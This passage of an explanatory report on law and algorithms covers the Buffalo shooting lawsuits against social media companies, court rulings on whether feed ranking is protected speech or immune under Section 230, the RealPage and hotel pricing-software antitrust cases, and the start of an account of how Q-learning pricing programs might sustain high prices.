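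### The Buffalo shooting cases

On 14 May 2022 an 18-year-old white supremacist, Payton Gendron, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and wounded three others. He later told a court that he had "believed what I read online and acted out of hate", KSL reported. Survivors and victims' families brought four lawsuits against the social media companies and many others, including the gunman's parents.

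The plaintiffs accepted that the racist material the Buffalo shooter read was constitutionally protected speech and that the companies could not be liable merely for publishing it, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* (2025). They said they were suing the companies as product designers. The New York Appellate Division's *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) lists badges, streaks, trophies and emojis among the features they complained of. They also objected to recommendation algorithms that fed the shooter "a steady stream of racist and violent content", in the words of the official summary of New York Courts' *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*.

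A trial judge let the claims proceed in March 2024. In July 2025 the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, reversed that decision three to two, holding that Section 230 and the First Amendment both protected the companies. The majority doubted that the lawsuits were about design, reasoning that nobody could plausibly claim Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos".

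The design argument is stronger in K.G.M.'s case because part of her injury does not depend on what she watched. A child can lose sleep and neglect school over cat videos. The damage to her body image is less clear, since it may have come partly from other people's pictures. In Buffalo, the racist content was essential to the harm. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Gupta Wessler (2026) tried to address this problem in their brief to the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals. They argued that the platforms were addictive regardless of content, and that this addiction was enough to connect the platforms to the shooting. Alternatively, they argued that Section 230 did not apply even if content was one of the causes, because the duty to design a safe product is different from a publisher's duty.

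The Court of Appeals ruled against the plaintiffs on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* said that for the largest companies the court had relied on different reasoning from the lower court's and left immunity undecided. The passages that Goldman (2026) quotes from the opinion in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* support that account. The lower court's result therefore stands, but only part of it still rests on Section 230. The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*, a Reuters report, said instead that the court had let stand a ruling that the companies were immune.

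| Defendants | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan | Claims fail: the complaints identified no addictive features of these services that could take the claims outside Section 230 | Agreed that the claims fail, because the complaints did not allege that these products were addictive |
| Meta, Instagram, Snap, Alphabet, Google, YouTube and Reddit | Claims fail: the shooting was not a foreseeable result of how the companies designed their platforms. Section 230 not decided | Some claims should go forward |

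#### What the majority decided

For the second group, the majority relied on proximate cause, a doctrine that limits liability to causes connected closely enough to the harm. Courts often ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did. Another person's deliberate crime usually breaks the connection, unless that crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against, as when a landlord leaves a street door broken and a burglar walks in.

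The majority held that Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", and that no jury needed to consider the matter. Its unsigned opinion runs to six paragraphs. A footnote limits the ruling to the unusual facts of the case, in which the plaintiffs alleged that addictive features had harmed the gunman, not that the features had harmed them directly. A New York teenager who brought a claim like K.G.M.'s would therefore not face this obstacle. Goldman, a specialist in internet law, suspects that the majority included the footnote to secure Judge Caitlin Halligan's vote.

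#### Halligan's concurrence

Halligan's vote decided the case, but she agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products", meaning products whose design could make the companies liable for the harm. So four of the seven judges accepted that part of the plaintiffs' case. Halligan also had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could allege a sufficient connection between a platform's design and harm to young users' mental health.

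She could not find such a connection to the murders. Gendron had researched and planned extensively before an extraordinarily violent attack, and she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of someone's violent crime. The plaintiffs acknowledged that content was a necessary link. She also worried that if a correlation between social media use and a harmful act by any user were enough, liability "would sweep broadly, to say the least".

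In Section 230 cases, New York's courts had asked whether a platform was exercising "traditional editorial functions". Halligan said that this test did little to settle whether what modern platforms do counts as such a function. She left the question open, so the Fourth Circuit's answer does not settle it for New York.

#### Rivera's dissent

Judge Jenny Rivera, joined by Chief Judge Rowan Wilson and Judge Shirley Troutman, would have let the plaintiffs try to prove their case against the second group. She argued that no law required the court to bar their claims. She noted that Gendron had called himself an "addict" in his diary and written that his "mental health has seriously degraded". In her view, a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice that their products could contribute to one.

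Much of the disagreement comes from how people describe the event that the companies had to foresee. Nobody at YouTube or Reddit could have predicted this attack by this user, but it is much easier to predict that a service with a vast audience might help push some user towards violence, like the occasional long wait for one of Matthias's lifts. Rivera's approach deals better with harms that recur. But Halligan's worry applies most strongly here, because almost every kind of crime is statistically foreseeable on a large enough platform. To blame a design choice, a plaintiff would need evidence that it led to more such crimes than would have happened without it. The families never had the chance to look for that evidence in the companies' files, and they might not have found any.

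Other facts make causation harder to prove. In an investigation published in October 2022, the state attorney general named 4chan and Reddit in particular as influences on Gendron's beliefs. 4chan is a message board without personalized feeds. If he absorbed much of his racism there, ranking software can explain only part of his radicalization.

John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, objected to the distinction between users and third parties. He told the public broadcaster BTPM that, taken to its conclusion, it would let the gunman sue over his own addiction while the people he killed had no claim. That result sounds perverse, but it follows from the ordinary idea that a careless person owes more to those directly exposed to the danger. Legislatures can change this when they think it unjust. New York, for example, lets people injured by a drunk person sue a bar that unlawfully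 sold that person alcohol. Elmore's team plans to press for legislation on social media.

Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group that supported the companies, holds Gendron responsible. She fears that liability for recommending users' posts would encourage platforms to suppress controversial discussion. Whether or not she is right about the law, she recognises that someone makes the recommendations, which she calls "editorial decisions".

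### Liability for ranking itself

An endless feed and an automatic video player are fairly easy to separate from any particular post, but ranking is harder to separate because its purpose is to choose between posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the Buffalo case in July 2026, proposed a middle position in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), under which a platform would keep its immunity for recommending content but not for design or engineering decisions that cause harm.

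Infinite scrolling is easy to put on one side of that line, and the recommendation of a single video on the other. The weights in X's published formula are harder to place. Counting a reply ten times as much as a like is an engineering decision that applies to every post, but its only effect is to change which posts people see.

A New Mexico court has taken a broader view than the Knight Institute. In March 2026 a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties in the state's lawsuit over child safety on the company's platforms. On 6 August, the court ruled in the same case that Section 230 does not protect product design, algorithms or engagement features, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. By including algorithms, the ruling went beyond the features that K.G.M.'s lawyers had stressed. The trial court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and it is hard to reconcile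 with the Fourth Circuit's view that automated recommendation is still publishing.

On 17 September 2026, a German court held Meta liable for fake advertisements because of how its systems rank them. Section 230 does not apply in Germany. European law generally protects a company that stores other people's material until it knows, or has clear signs, that something is illegal, and then requires it to act quickly. A service can lose that protection if it plays too active a part in presenting the material.

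Critics reasonably object that the ruling abandons a sound rule that tied liability to knowledge. Under that rule, a company becomes responsible once it can identify a particular advertisement and remove it. If ranking alone removes the protection, the company may be liable for a fake advertisement that nobody has reported, and it might reject honest advertisers to be safe. Nearly every large service ranks what it displays, so the exception could also leave few of them protected.

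The knowledge rule also has a weakness, because it can reward a company for not looking. Meta may not know about a particular fake but still be able to measure how many fakes its system promotes. A rule based on what the company could reasonably have discovered would hold it liable for failing to look, but not for every fraud it missed. Such a rule would be closer to negligence than to either rule in the dispute.

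### A missing operator and an operator the law does not reach

The plaintiffs in these cases could easily identify whom to sue. K.G.M. sued the companies whose apps she used, and the New York judges disagreed about foreseeability but not about who designed the platforms. In M.P. v. Meta, the court used Facebook's control as part of its reason for dismissing the claim, referring to what "Facebook has chosen to automate". Immunity for editorial decisions assumes that someone made them.

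The two situations differ in whether removing the legal obstacle would give the plaintiff a defendant who could explain or change the system. Without Section 230, the plaintiffs in M.P. could have questioned Facebook about its recommendations, though they would still have needed to prove that these caused the shooting. If nobody had been able to alter the recommendations, a change in the law would have let the plaintiffs collect money from a company, but no one could have corrected the fault.

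Causation needs more care than immunity, because a failure to prove it can mean that the identified operator didn't cause the harm. The Buffalo majority held that the alleged connection was too remote for the companies to be legally liable. It did not find that they had done nothing wrong, or that social media had no influence on Gendron. The case also has a problem of many hands, because he used several services. Even a full trial might not have shown how much each one contributed, although each company could have explained its own design.

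Dyson's slogan therefore misdescribes the families' position. They knew which companies ran the feeds, but the court ended their claims before those companies had to explain how the feeds worked. K.G.M.'s lawyers were able to question Zuckerberg about this, but future plaintiffs with the same complaint may not get that chance if Meta's reading of Section 230 prevails.

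## Whether a feed's ranking counts as anyone's speech

Social media companies sued for damages often reply that somebody else wrote the harmful posts. But when a state tries to regulate their feeds, the same companies argue that a feed is their own expression, shaped by their employees' judgement. In the regulation cases, a company benefits from showing that its employees control the feed, and the state benefits from showing that those employees weren't expressing anything.

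### Why courts look for a human choice

The First Amendment stops American governments from restricting speech, and it can protect someone who only selects and arranges what others say. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because choosing what goes into a paper is an editor's job. In 1995 it let the organisers of a parade exclude a gay and lesbian group whose message they did not want to convey. But the protection covers only people and organisations that express something through their selection, and a list in date order probably expresses nothing.

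Software has no free-speech rights of its own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasons that corporations have such rights because they are made up of people who have them. So a company that objects to a law about its ranking software has to show that the law interferes with something people are expressing through the software.

### Moody v. NetChoice

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting large platforms' power to remove, demote or label posts. Trade associations representing Facebook, YouTube and others challenged both laws in their entirety. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, but five justices also explained how to treat Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

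Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority. Both companies publish standards describing content they disfavour, such as hate speech and false claims about vaccines, and write algorithms to enforce those standards. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed. Kagan compared the companies to the editor of an opinion page who prints many views but considers some off-limits. Users write the individual posts, but "the larger offering is the platform's". A company therefore makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to decide what a feed displays and in what order.

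In a footnote, the majority declined to decide about feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent standards. Barrett, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately about three kinds of system:

- People decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and write an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects their choice even if nobody checks the deletions.
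- An algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. Barrett thought the law might treat this differently.
- A platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove "hateful" content, so that a language model determines what is hateful. Barrett asked whether any human being has then chosen to reject a particular view.

She left the last question open. It resembles Dyson's claim that nobody has their hands on the wheel but is more precise. In her example about the candidate, nobody approves each deletion, yet the choice is still human because people decided which posts the program should look for.

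Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, was more sceptical. He wrote that platforms rank posts by factors they "have not revealed and may not even know", and asked whether decisions that programmers can't explain are as expressive as human ones. He was grouping factors a company keeps secret with factors it doesn't know, but a company may have chosen every factor it keeps secret.

### A mirror with no message

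California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts "addictive feeds", defined as feeds that select or rank users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. The law exempts some uses of information, such as showing posts from an account that the user has expressly asked to see. A company may not give an addictive feed to someone it knows to be a minor unless a parent consents. Parents must also be able to limit the time a child spends on one, with a default of one hour a day.

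NetChoice challenged this law too. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the region ruled in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025) that the association could not argue about individual feeds on its members' behalf. Each feed might fall anywhere between expressing a platform's own message and reflecting its users' preferences, so each company had to supply its own evidence. Meta, TikTok and Google then filed separate suits against Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

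On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila refused to suspend the law while the cases continue (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Each company had described a message that it said its feed conveys. TikTok's message was that the videos are consistent with its values and that "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining". Davila answered that the companies don't decide what is interesting, because they rely on predictions from each user's history, and called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

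The companies pointed out that their employees develop and monitor these systems and chose user engagement as an objective. Davila did not dispute that, but he held that human involvement cannot make something expressive if it isn't already, and that a decision to maximise engagement is not a message. He adopted California's comparison to a fill-in-the-blank sentence, in which the companies tell each user that they think "blank" is interesting, but the algorithm fills in the blank.

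Davila distinguished personalisation from content moderation. When a company's staff decide to ban nudity, their choice carries what he called a "moral valence". By contrast, the company's software can show someone a series of cat videos without its executives having any opinion about cats. Davila rejected the companies' argument that moderation and personalisation were too intertwined to separate, because each company first excludes material that breaks its rules and then ranks what remains. SB 976 applies only to the personalisation.

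The mirror comparison leaves out part of the ranking process. Meta's expert described models that predict likes, comments and whether a user will finish a video. Meta combines these predictions into a single score. X's formula works similarly, and changing its weights can reorder the posts. A feed therefore reflects both the user and the company's decision about which reactions should count most. Davila also agreed with California that these feeds are like "dumb pipes" that emit whatever people put into them. That comparison is harder to defend, because a pipe doesn't rank its contents.

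His conclusion could still be right. A supermarket that puts milk at the back so that customers pass other shelves is deliberately influencing what they see, but few people would call that speech. The question is harder when the weights reflect an opinion. Facebook's weights for "meaningful social interactions" implied that exchanges with friends and family are worth more than other posts, which looks more like the work of Kagan's editor than that of a supermarket.

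The companies also argued that the law violates young users' right to receive information. Davila replied that these users can still search for anything on the platform. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, argues that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful material efficiently. Searching is less useful to someone who doesn't know what to search for, though the law lets a parent restore the personalised feed.

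The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. The companies appealed, and on 21 August he refused to block the law during the appeal because they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). They then asked the appeals court to block it and pressed that request in September, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

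### Illinois and the indifferent recommender

Illinois sued TikTok in October 2024, as did thirteen other states, alleging among other things that it misled the public about how addictive its app is. Zhao explains in *TikTok After Moody* that Illinois wrote its complaint to fit the footnote in Moody. The state alleges that TikTok trained its recommender to maximise engagement, using only the record of how people interacted with videos, and that the recommender gives no weight to subject, length or any other feature of the video itself. Such a system would rank a gardening video and a video about extreme dieting identically if the same people had responded to both in the same way.

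In June 2025 an Illinois judge let the case proceed, writing that Moody "explicitly excluded the type of claim" the state was making. At least ten attorneys general have now defeated TikTok's attempts to have their cases dismissed. Some judges gave other reasons, such as that endless scrolling can cause harm whatever a user is watching, or that the First Amendment does not protect a company that knowingly misleads its customers.

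Zhao draws a general test from the Illinois case. People shape a recommender mainly by choosing the data it learns from and the objective it maximises. If the data contain nothing about the videos themselves and the objective is engagement, the designers had no way to convey a preference for one kind of video over another. A court can apply this test using only the list of inputs and the objective, without understanding how the model reached any particular result.

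But few real feeds may be this indifferent. The legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao cites, think the class of algorithms the footnote covers is "probably close to nil", since every platform moderates. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* asks whether everything an algorithm does would be safe from regulation as long as it "does a little bit of moderation". Davila said no, because a court can assess each stage of the process separately. A court can do that when moderation comes before ranking, but not when one score combines them. X's ranking model works from users' histories, much as Illinois describes TikTok's, but X then adjusts the scores to help some little-known authors. Someone at X evidently thinks either that these authors deserve a larger audience, which sounds like an opinion, or that the feed works better if they get one, which does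 not.

### Anderson v. TikTok

In 2021 a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, Nylah Anderson, died while copying a stunt called the Blackout Challenge. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of it to her. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

The Third Circuit revived most of the case in August 2024. Judge Shwartz (2024), in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, reasoned in three steps:

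1. Section 230 protects TikTok from claims about other people's speech, but not from claims about its own.
2. Under Moody, a platform that compiles other people's posts through an expressive algorithm is engaging in speech of its own.
3. TikTok's recommendation of the video was therefore its own speech, and Section 230 doesn't cover it.

The ruling lets Nylah Anderson's mother try to prove her claims, but it doesn't establish that TikTok is liable. Shwartz also suggested that the result might differ if Nylah had found the video through a search, since TikTok would then look more like a library than a promoter.

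Anderson's lawyers argued that the feed conveys to users that the chosen videos will interest them. TikTok later argued in California that its feed conveys nearly the same message, but Davila held that the feed expressed nothing. The courts also worked from incompatible descriptions of the feed. TikTok accepted that the algorithm in Anderson's complaint did not respond solely to users' behaviour, while Illinois alleges that TikTok's algorithm responds only to that behaviour. Each court took the complaint before it as true, so neither description is an established fact.

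The ruling's weakest step is its move from constitutional speech to the statute. Moody concerned a company's right to choose what it displays, whereas Section 230 concerns who supplied the information that caused harm. TikTok chose the video, but another user made it. Shwartz acknowledged that earlier decisions in other federal appeals courts supported the opposite view. Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, attacks the ruling and notes that the Blackout Challenge is older than TikTok and the internet. The challenge's age affects how much blame TikTok might deserve, but many children could still first encounter it because a feed showed it to them.

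Judge Matey, who sat on the same panel, did not rely on the feed being speech. He read Section 230 as protecting TikTok for hosting the videos, but not for distributing and recommending videos it knew could be harmful. According to the complaint, TikTok knew that several children had already died and that its algorithm was sending the videos to children. Matey's approach ties responsibility to what the company knew and what it did next, which is closer to how people ordinarily assign blame than asking whether a ranking expresses a view.

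### Speech and immunity together

Critics of the platforms argue that if a feed is the company's speech, the company should answer for it as any other speaker would, and if it is nobody's speech, the state may regulate it like other products. Justice Clarence Thomas, whom Shwartz quotes, complained in 2024 that platforms claim to be "fully responsible for their websites" when this brings constitutional protection, but disclaim responsibility when it could bring liability. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* observes that the reasoning in Moody can "boomerang" on the companies that won it.

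The platforms reply that the First Amendment and Section 230 can apply together. On 4 November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok invoked both when they sued to stop a newer California law that bars addictive feeds and autoplay for children under 16, as IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reported.

There is a good argument that a platform keeps its Section 230 immunity when it ranks other people's posts. A newspaper editor who selects readers' letters exercises editorial judgement, but the letters are still the readers' words. Section 230 protects online services in the publisher's role, so Congress must have expected them to make such selections. And if a platform lost its immunity because applying its own standards turned the feed into its own speech, its safest course would be to moderate less, as it was under the Prodigy ruling.

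The argument is less convincing when the harm comes from the selection itself. A company that repeatedly sends one child videos about self-harm has done something that none of the videos' creators did. Section 230 gives immunity for information from other people, and extending that to the company's decision to send it repeatedly requires a somewhat strained reading.

The dilemma also assumes that the two laws ask the same question, which they don't. There are at least four positions:

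| Position on the feed | Free-speech protection against regulation | Section 230 immunity |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own speech (Shwartz) | Yes | No |
| The company's selection of other people's speech (the platforms) | Yes | Yes |
| A mirror of the user (Davila on speech, Mondaq on immunity) | No | Probably |
| The company's product design (EPIC) | No | No |

Mondaq draws the third combination from Davila's ruling, although Davila did not mention Section 230. On its reading, a feed that only passes on what users post and prefer should qualify for immunity as other people's speech. The privacy group EPIC supported California in that case. One of its lawyers, McBrien, wrote *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024). He agrees that Section 230 should not block claims about TikTok's algorithmic design, but doubts Shwartz's reasoning.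 EPIC's position is coherent because a company can design a feed without expressing anything through it.

### Whether Barrett asked the right question

Some lawyers think Barrett should not have raised the matter. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy objected that she was discussing an algorithm that no one seemed to be putting forward. That was a fair criticism of an opinion in a case about content moderation, but within months Illinois had sued over an algorithm of this kind. In *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, a podcast from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold calls her opinion "oddly popular, wholly wrong" and defends First Amendment protection for algorithms and AI.

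Zhao discusses two arguments for a similar view. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin says that algorithms maximise engagement because people programmed them to, so they serve human goals in producing an expressive product. Zhao objects that, by this reasoning, a company could claim that even a list in date order conveys a message about relevance. Stuart Benjamin, another law professor, compares feeds with cable television. The Supreme Court protected cable operators' choice of channels, although they chose partly by guessing what customers wanted. Zhao replies that a person choosing channels inevitably judges what is on them, while a system trained only on users' behaviour cannot make such a judgement. His reply succeeds only if Illinois has described TikTok's system correctly.

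Barrett's question about AI moderation is easier to answer when people review the tool's decisions or write the rules it applies. An owner who tells an employee to remove "hateful" posts may not have defined the word either, but can correct the employee after seeing the results. An owner who reviews an AI tool's decisions and keeps using it has adopted its standard in much the same way. X's use of Grok to predict whether posts break its rules is close to Barrett's example, but people at X wrote those rules. Her doubt is strongest when the owners never look at what the tool removes. Even then, they chose to use it without checking, and they can be responsible for that choice whether or not it expresses anything.

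### What follows when a court finds no speaker

A feed can have an operator even if a court rules that the feed expresses no one's view. SB 976 places its duties on the "operator" of a service, and Davila let California enforce them against three companies. The law would be pointless if those companies could not change what their systems show to children. The evidence, including testimony about how engineers set objectives and combine predictions, failed to prove that the feeds convey a message, but it helps show who controls what they display.

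Davila's finding can make it easier for a legislature to impose duties on the operator before anyone is injured. It does less for someone already injured, who still needs a legal claim and may face the argument that a feed merely mirroring its users deserves immunity. Shwartz's reasoning gets the injured person past Section 230 but makes it harder for the state to regulate the feed beforehand. Neither ruling requires a company to justify its choice of objective, though either could lead to a trial in which lawyers ask about it.

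Treating a feed as a literal mirror of its user also carries a risk. A New York judge who refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok used the phrase "the editorial choices of the user" in describing the state's claim. The phrase helped the state because it meant that the choices weren't TikTok's speech. But a company defending a damages claim could use it to suggest that a child chose what the feed displayed. The software made its predictions from the child's behaviour, but the child had no say in what it predicted or how much each prediction counted.

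Meta has meanwhile agreed to change some of its feeds without a court deciding whether they are speech. In a settlement with many states in August 2026, it promised to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and to offer a feed without algorithmic ranking, which teenagers can choose and parents can make the default. Meta put the total cost at about $18 billion, according to IBTimes UK. But part of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting specified measures and making matching payments, and neither company has joined.

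## Rent-setting software and pricing programs that learn

Judges in a price-fixing case ask whether competitors agreed on prices, not whether software expresses an opinion. American landlords who used rent-setting software from the Texas company RealPage left a good deal of evidence on that question, but there may be none when sellers use separate programs that each learn to keep prices high.

### How RealPage turned landlords' data into rents

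RealPage licenses what the property business calls revenue management software, which recommends rents for flats. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, a company that manages more than 240,000 American flats, describes how it worked:

1. Landlords recorded applications, signed leases, renewals and expected vacancies in the software they used to run their buildings.
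2. RealPage collected this information daily, from competing landlords as well as from Willow Bridge.
3. Its models used the data to calculate a recommended rent for each floor plan.
4. Willow Bridge's staff reviewed the recommendations every day and used them to set rents, sometimes for individual flats.

Much of this information was private. Anyone can look up the advertised rent at the building across the street, but not how many of its tenants have just refused to renew. A landlord who has to guess may cut the rent to be safe. If software has already taken the neighbour's vacancies into account, the landlord has less reason to cut it.

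The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added Willow Bridge and five other property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data for use in each other's pricing, and that each landlord unlawfully agreed with RealPage to align its rents with those of competitors by using the software as designed. The Justice Department also said that some features limited how far recommended rents could fall, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers exchanged sensitive information. The landlords also allegedly talked directly to one another about rents, strategy and the settings they used in RealPage's software.

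The companies and people in this account are easy to identify. RealPage designed the models, the landlords supplied the data and chose whether to accept the results, and their employees met. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in and around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

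### What the settlements require

RealPage settled with the federal government on 24 November 2025. Under the terms the Justice Department published, the company must:

- stop using competitors' private data when the software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old;
- not model local effects for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents;
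- stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and stop discussing pricing strategies or trends drawn from private data at its meetings on the software;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court, and help the government against the landlords.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's deal with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The deal lasts seven years but could end after four, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*.

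The difference between calculating a rent and training a model explains the 12-month rule. A model trained on old leases can learn how tenants usually respond to a higher rent, but it can't show that a competitor has forty empty flats this week. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked the government how much of the data entered by property owners RealPage could still use to calculate rents, and why that use was consistent with the settlement's aims. It also asked how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules, which is a fair question because landlords who follow the same rules could move their rents together even if each supplied only its own figures.

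Willow Bridge's proposed settlement, filed on 6 July 2026, would bar the landlord from using software that draws on competitors' private data to set rents, limits rent cuts by reference to competing properties, or was trained on data from outside Willow Bridge. It also could not pool data from different owners, even if all of them were its own clients. If it built its own program, the government could read the code. If it used another company's program, it would need a certificate that the product met these conditions, or it would be assigned a monitor. Its staff would have to stay away from RealPage's meetings of competing landlords.

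Neither settlement is an admission. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) for RealPage states that it is not evidence against any party and that no court had tried any issue of fact or law. Willow Bridge also settled without a trial. In October 2026 a judge in Tennessee approved $359.9 million in settlements for renters with 41 landlords and managers, all of whom deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reported that payments depend partly on estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the market. Those percentages come from a formula for dividing the money and aren't a court's finding about how much the software raised rents.

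RealPage may still have to defend its past conduct. Renters' claims against it continue, and on 1 October 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss the states' claims (Perlman 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). For future conduct, the federal settlements create an unusually strong forum in Bovens's sense, because officials can question Willow Bridge's employees and inspect its code, and a court can punish the company for breaking the terms.

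### One supplier, two appeals courts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. Lawyers compare price-fixing through a common supplier to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, each competitor's contract with it is a spoke, and the rim is an agreement among the competitors, without which there are only separate contracts.

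Two federal appeals courts have considered this for hotels that used the same pricing software from Cendyn. In both cases, guests said that hotels accepted about 90 per cent of the software's recommendations, and that staff needed special permission to override it.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The guests had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels conspired with one another, so Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, assumed that each hotel had bought the software independently. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a late check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others. The guests hadn't alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another, and Bea said in a footnote that such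 an allegation might have changed the analysis. He also left open the case of a firm that gives a third party binding power over its prices.

On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit ruled the other way in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, reviving a lawsuit over casino-hotels in Atlantic City. These guests did allege pooling. They said that the software received each hotel's current prices and occupancy, processed them together and recommended a price to each, and that all the hotels knew this. Cendyn allegedly told hotels to override the recommendations only in extreme circumstances and scored them on how often they did. A former executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

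The judges adopted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

The guests' economic evidence also impressed the court, though they must still prove their case. A casino-hotel normally has a strong reason to fill its rooms cheaply, since guests gamble. Yet in 2022 the hotels together let 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping prices up, which seems too quick a conclusion. Annual reports cited in the opinion show that casinos' share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72 to 55 per cent between 2017 and 2019, while rooms' share rose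 from 11 to 19. If rooms were becoming a business in their own right, a hotel might raise its prices without relying on other hotels to do the same, though higher prices could equally explain the larger share. One of the six hotels, the newly opened Hard Rock, showed no clear price trend and mostly gained guests.

Lawyers disagree about how deep the conflict between the two courts is. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, write only that the decision "potentially creates a conflict". A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* calls it a split and stresses the allegation of pooled data. Most of the difference comes from what the two groups of guests alleged, but the courts also interpreted the same 90 per cent figure differently. Bea thought a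 hotel might just trust the advice or find it convenient, whereas the Third Circuit took the figure as evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026, three months before the Third Circuit ruled.

### California's AB 325

California changed its competition law while these cases were under way. Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data, public or private, to influence a price or commercial term.

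AB 325 forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was mostly illegal already. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends. The law doesn't define coercion, so a California court may have to decide whether scoring hotels on their overrides counts as coercion.

The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's competition statute. A plaintiff must describe facts that make an agreement plausible, but need not describe facts that tend to rule out independent action. If the Las Vegas guests had sued under such a law, they would probably have shown that the software was a common pricing algorithm, because it used competitors' public prices, but they would still have had to show an agreement or coercion.

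A seller that builds its own program and shares it with nobody falls outside the definition, even if a seller across the street does the same.

### How high prices can last without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations each earn £100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £150 that day. The other then cuts its own price, and both earn £60 a day until prices recover. The undercutter gains £50 on the first day and loses £40 on each day of the price war, so it ends up worse off if the war lasts two days or more. If both owners see this, they may keep the price high without communicating, which is called tacit collusion.

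People find it hard to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, especially when there are many sellers, because each must guess how the others will respond. Economists began to ask whether software could learn to do this by trial and error.

They have mostly studied Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profit counting for less. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

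new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q(s′)]

Here *s* is the situation, usually the prices both sellers charged last time, *a* is the price chosen, and *s′* is the situation that results. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much weight future profits get.

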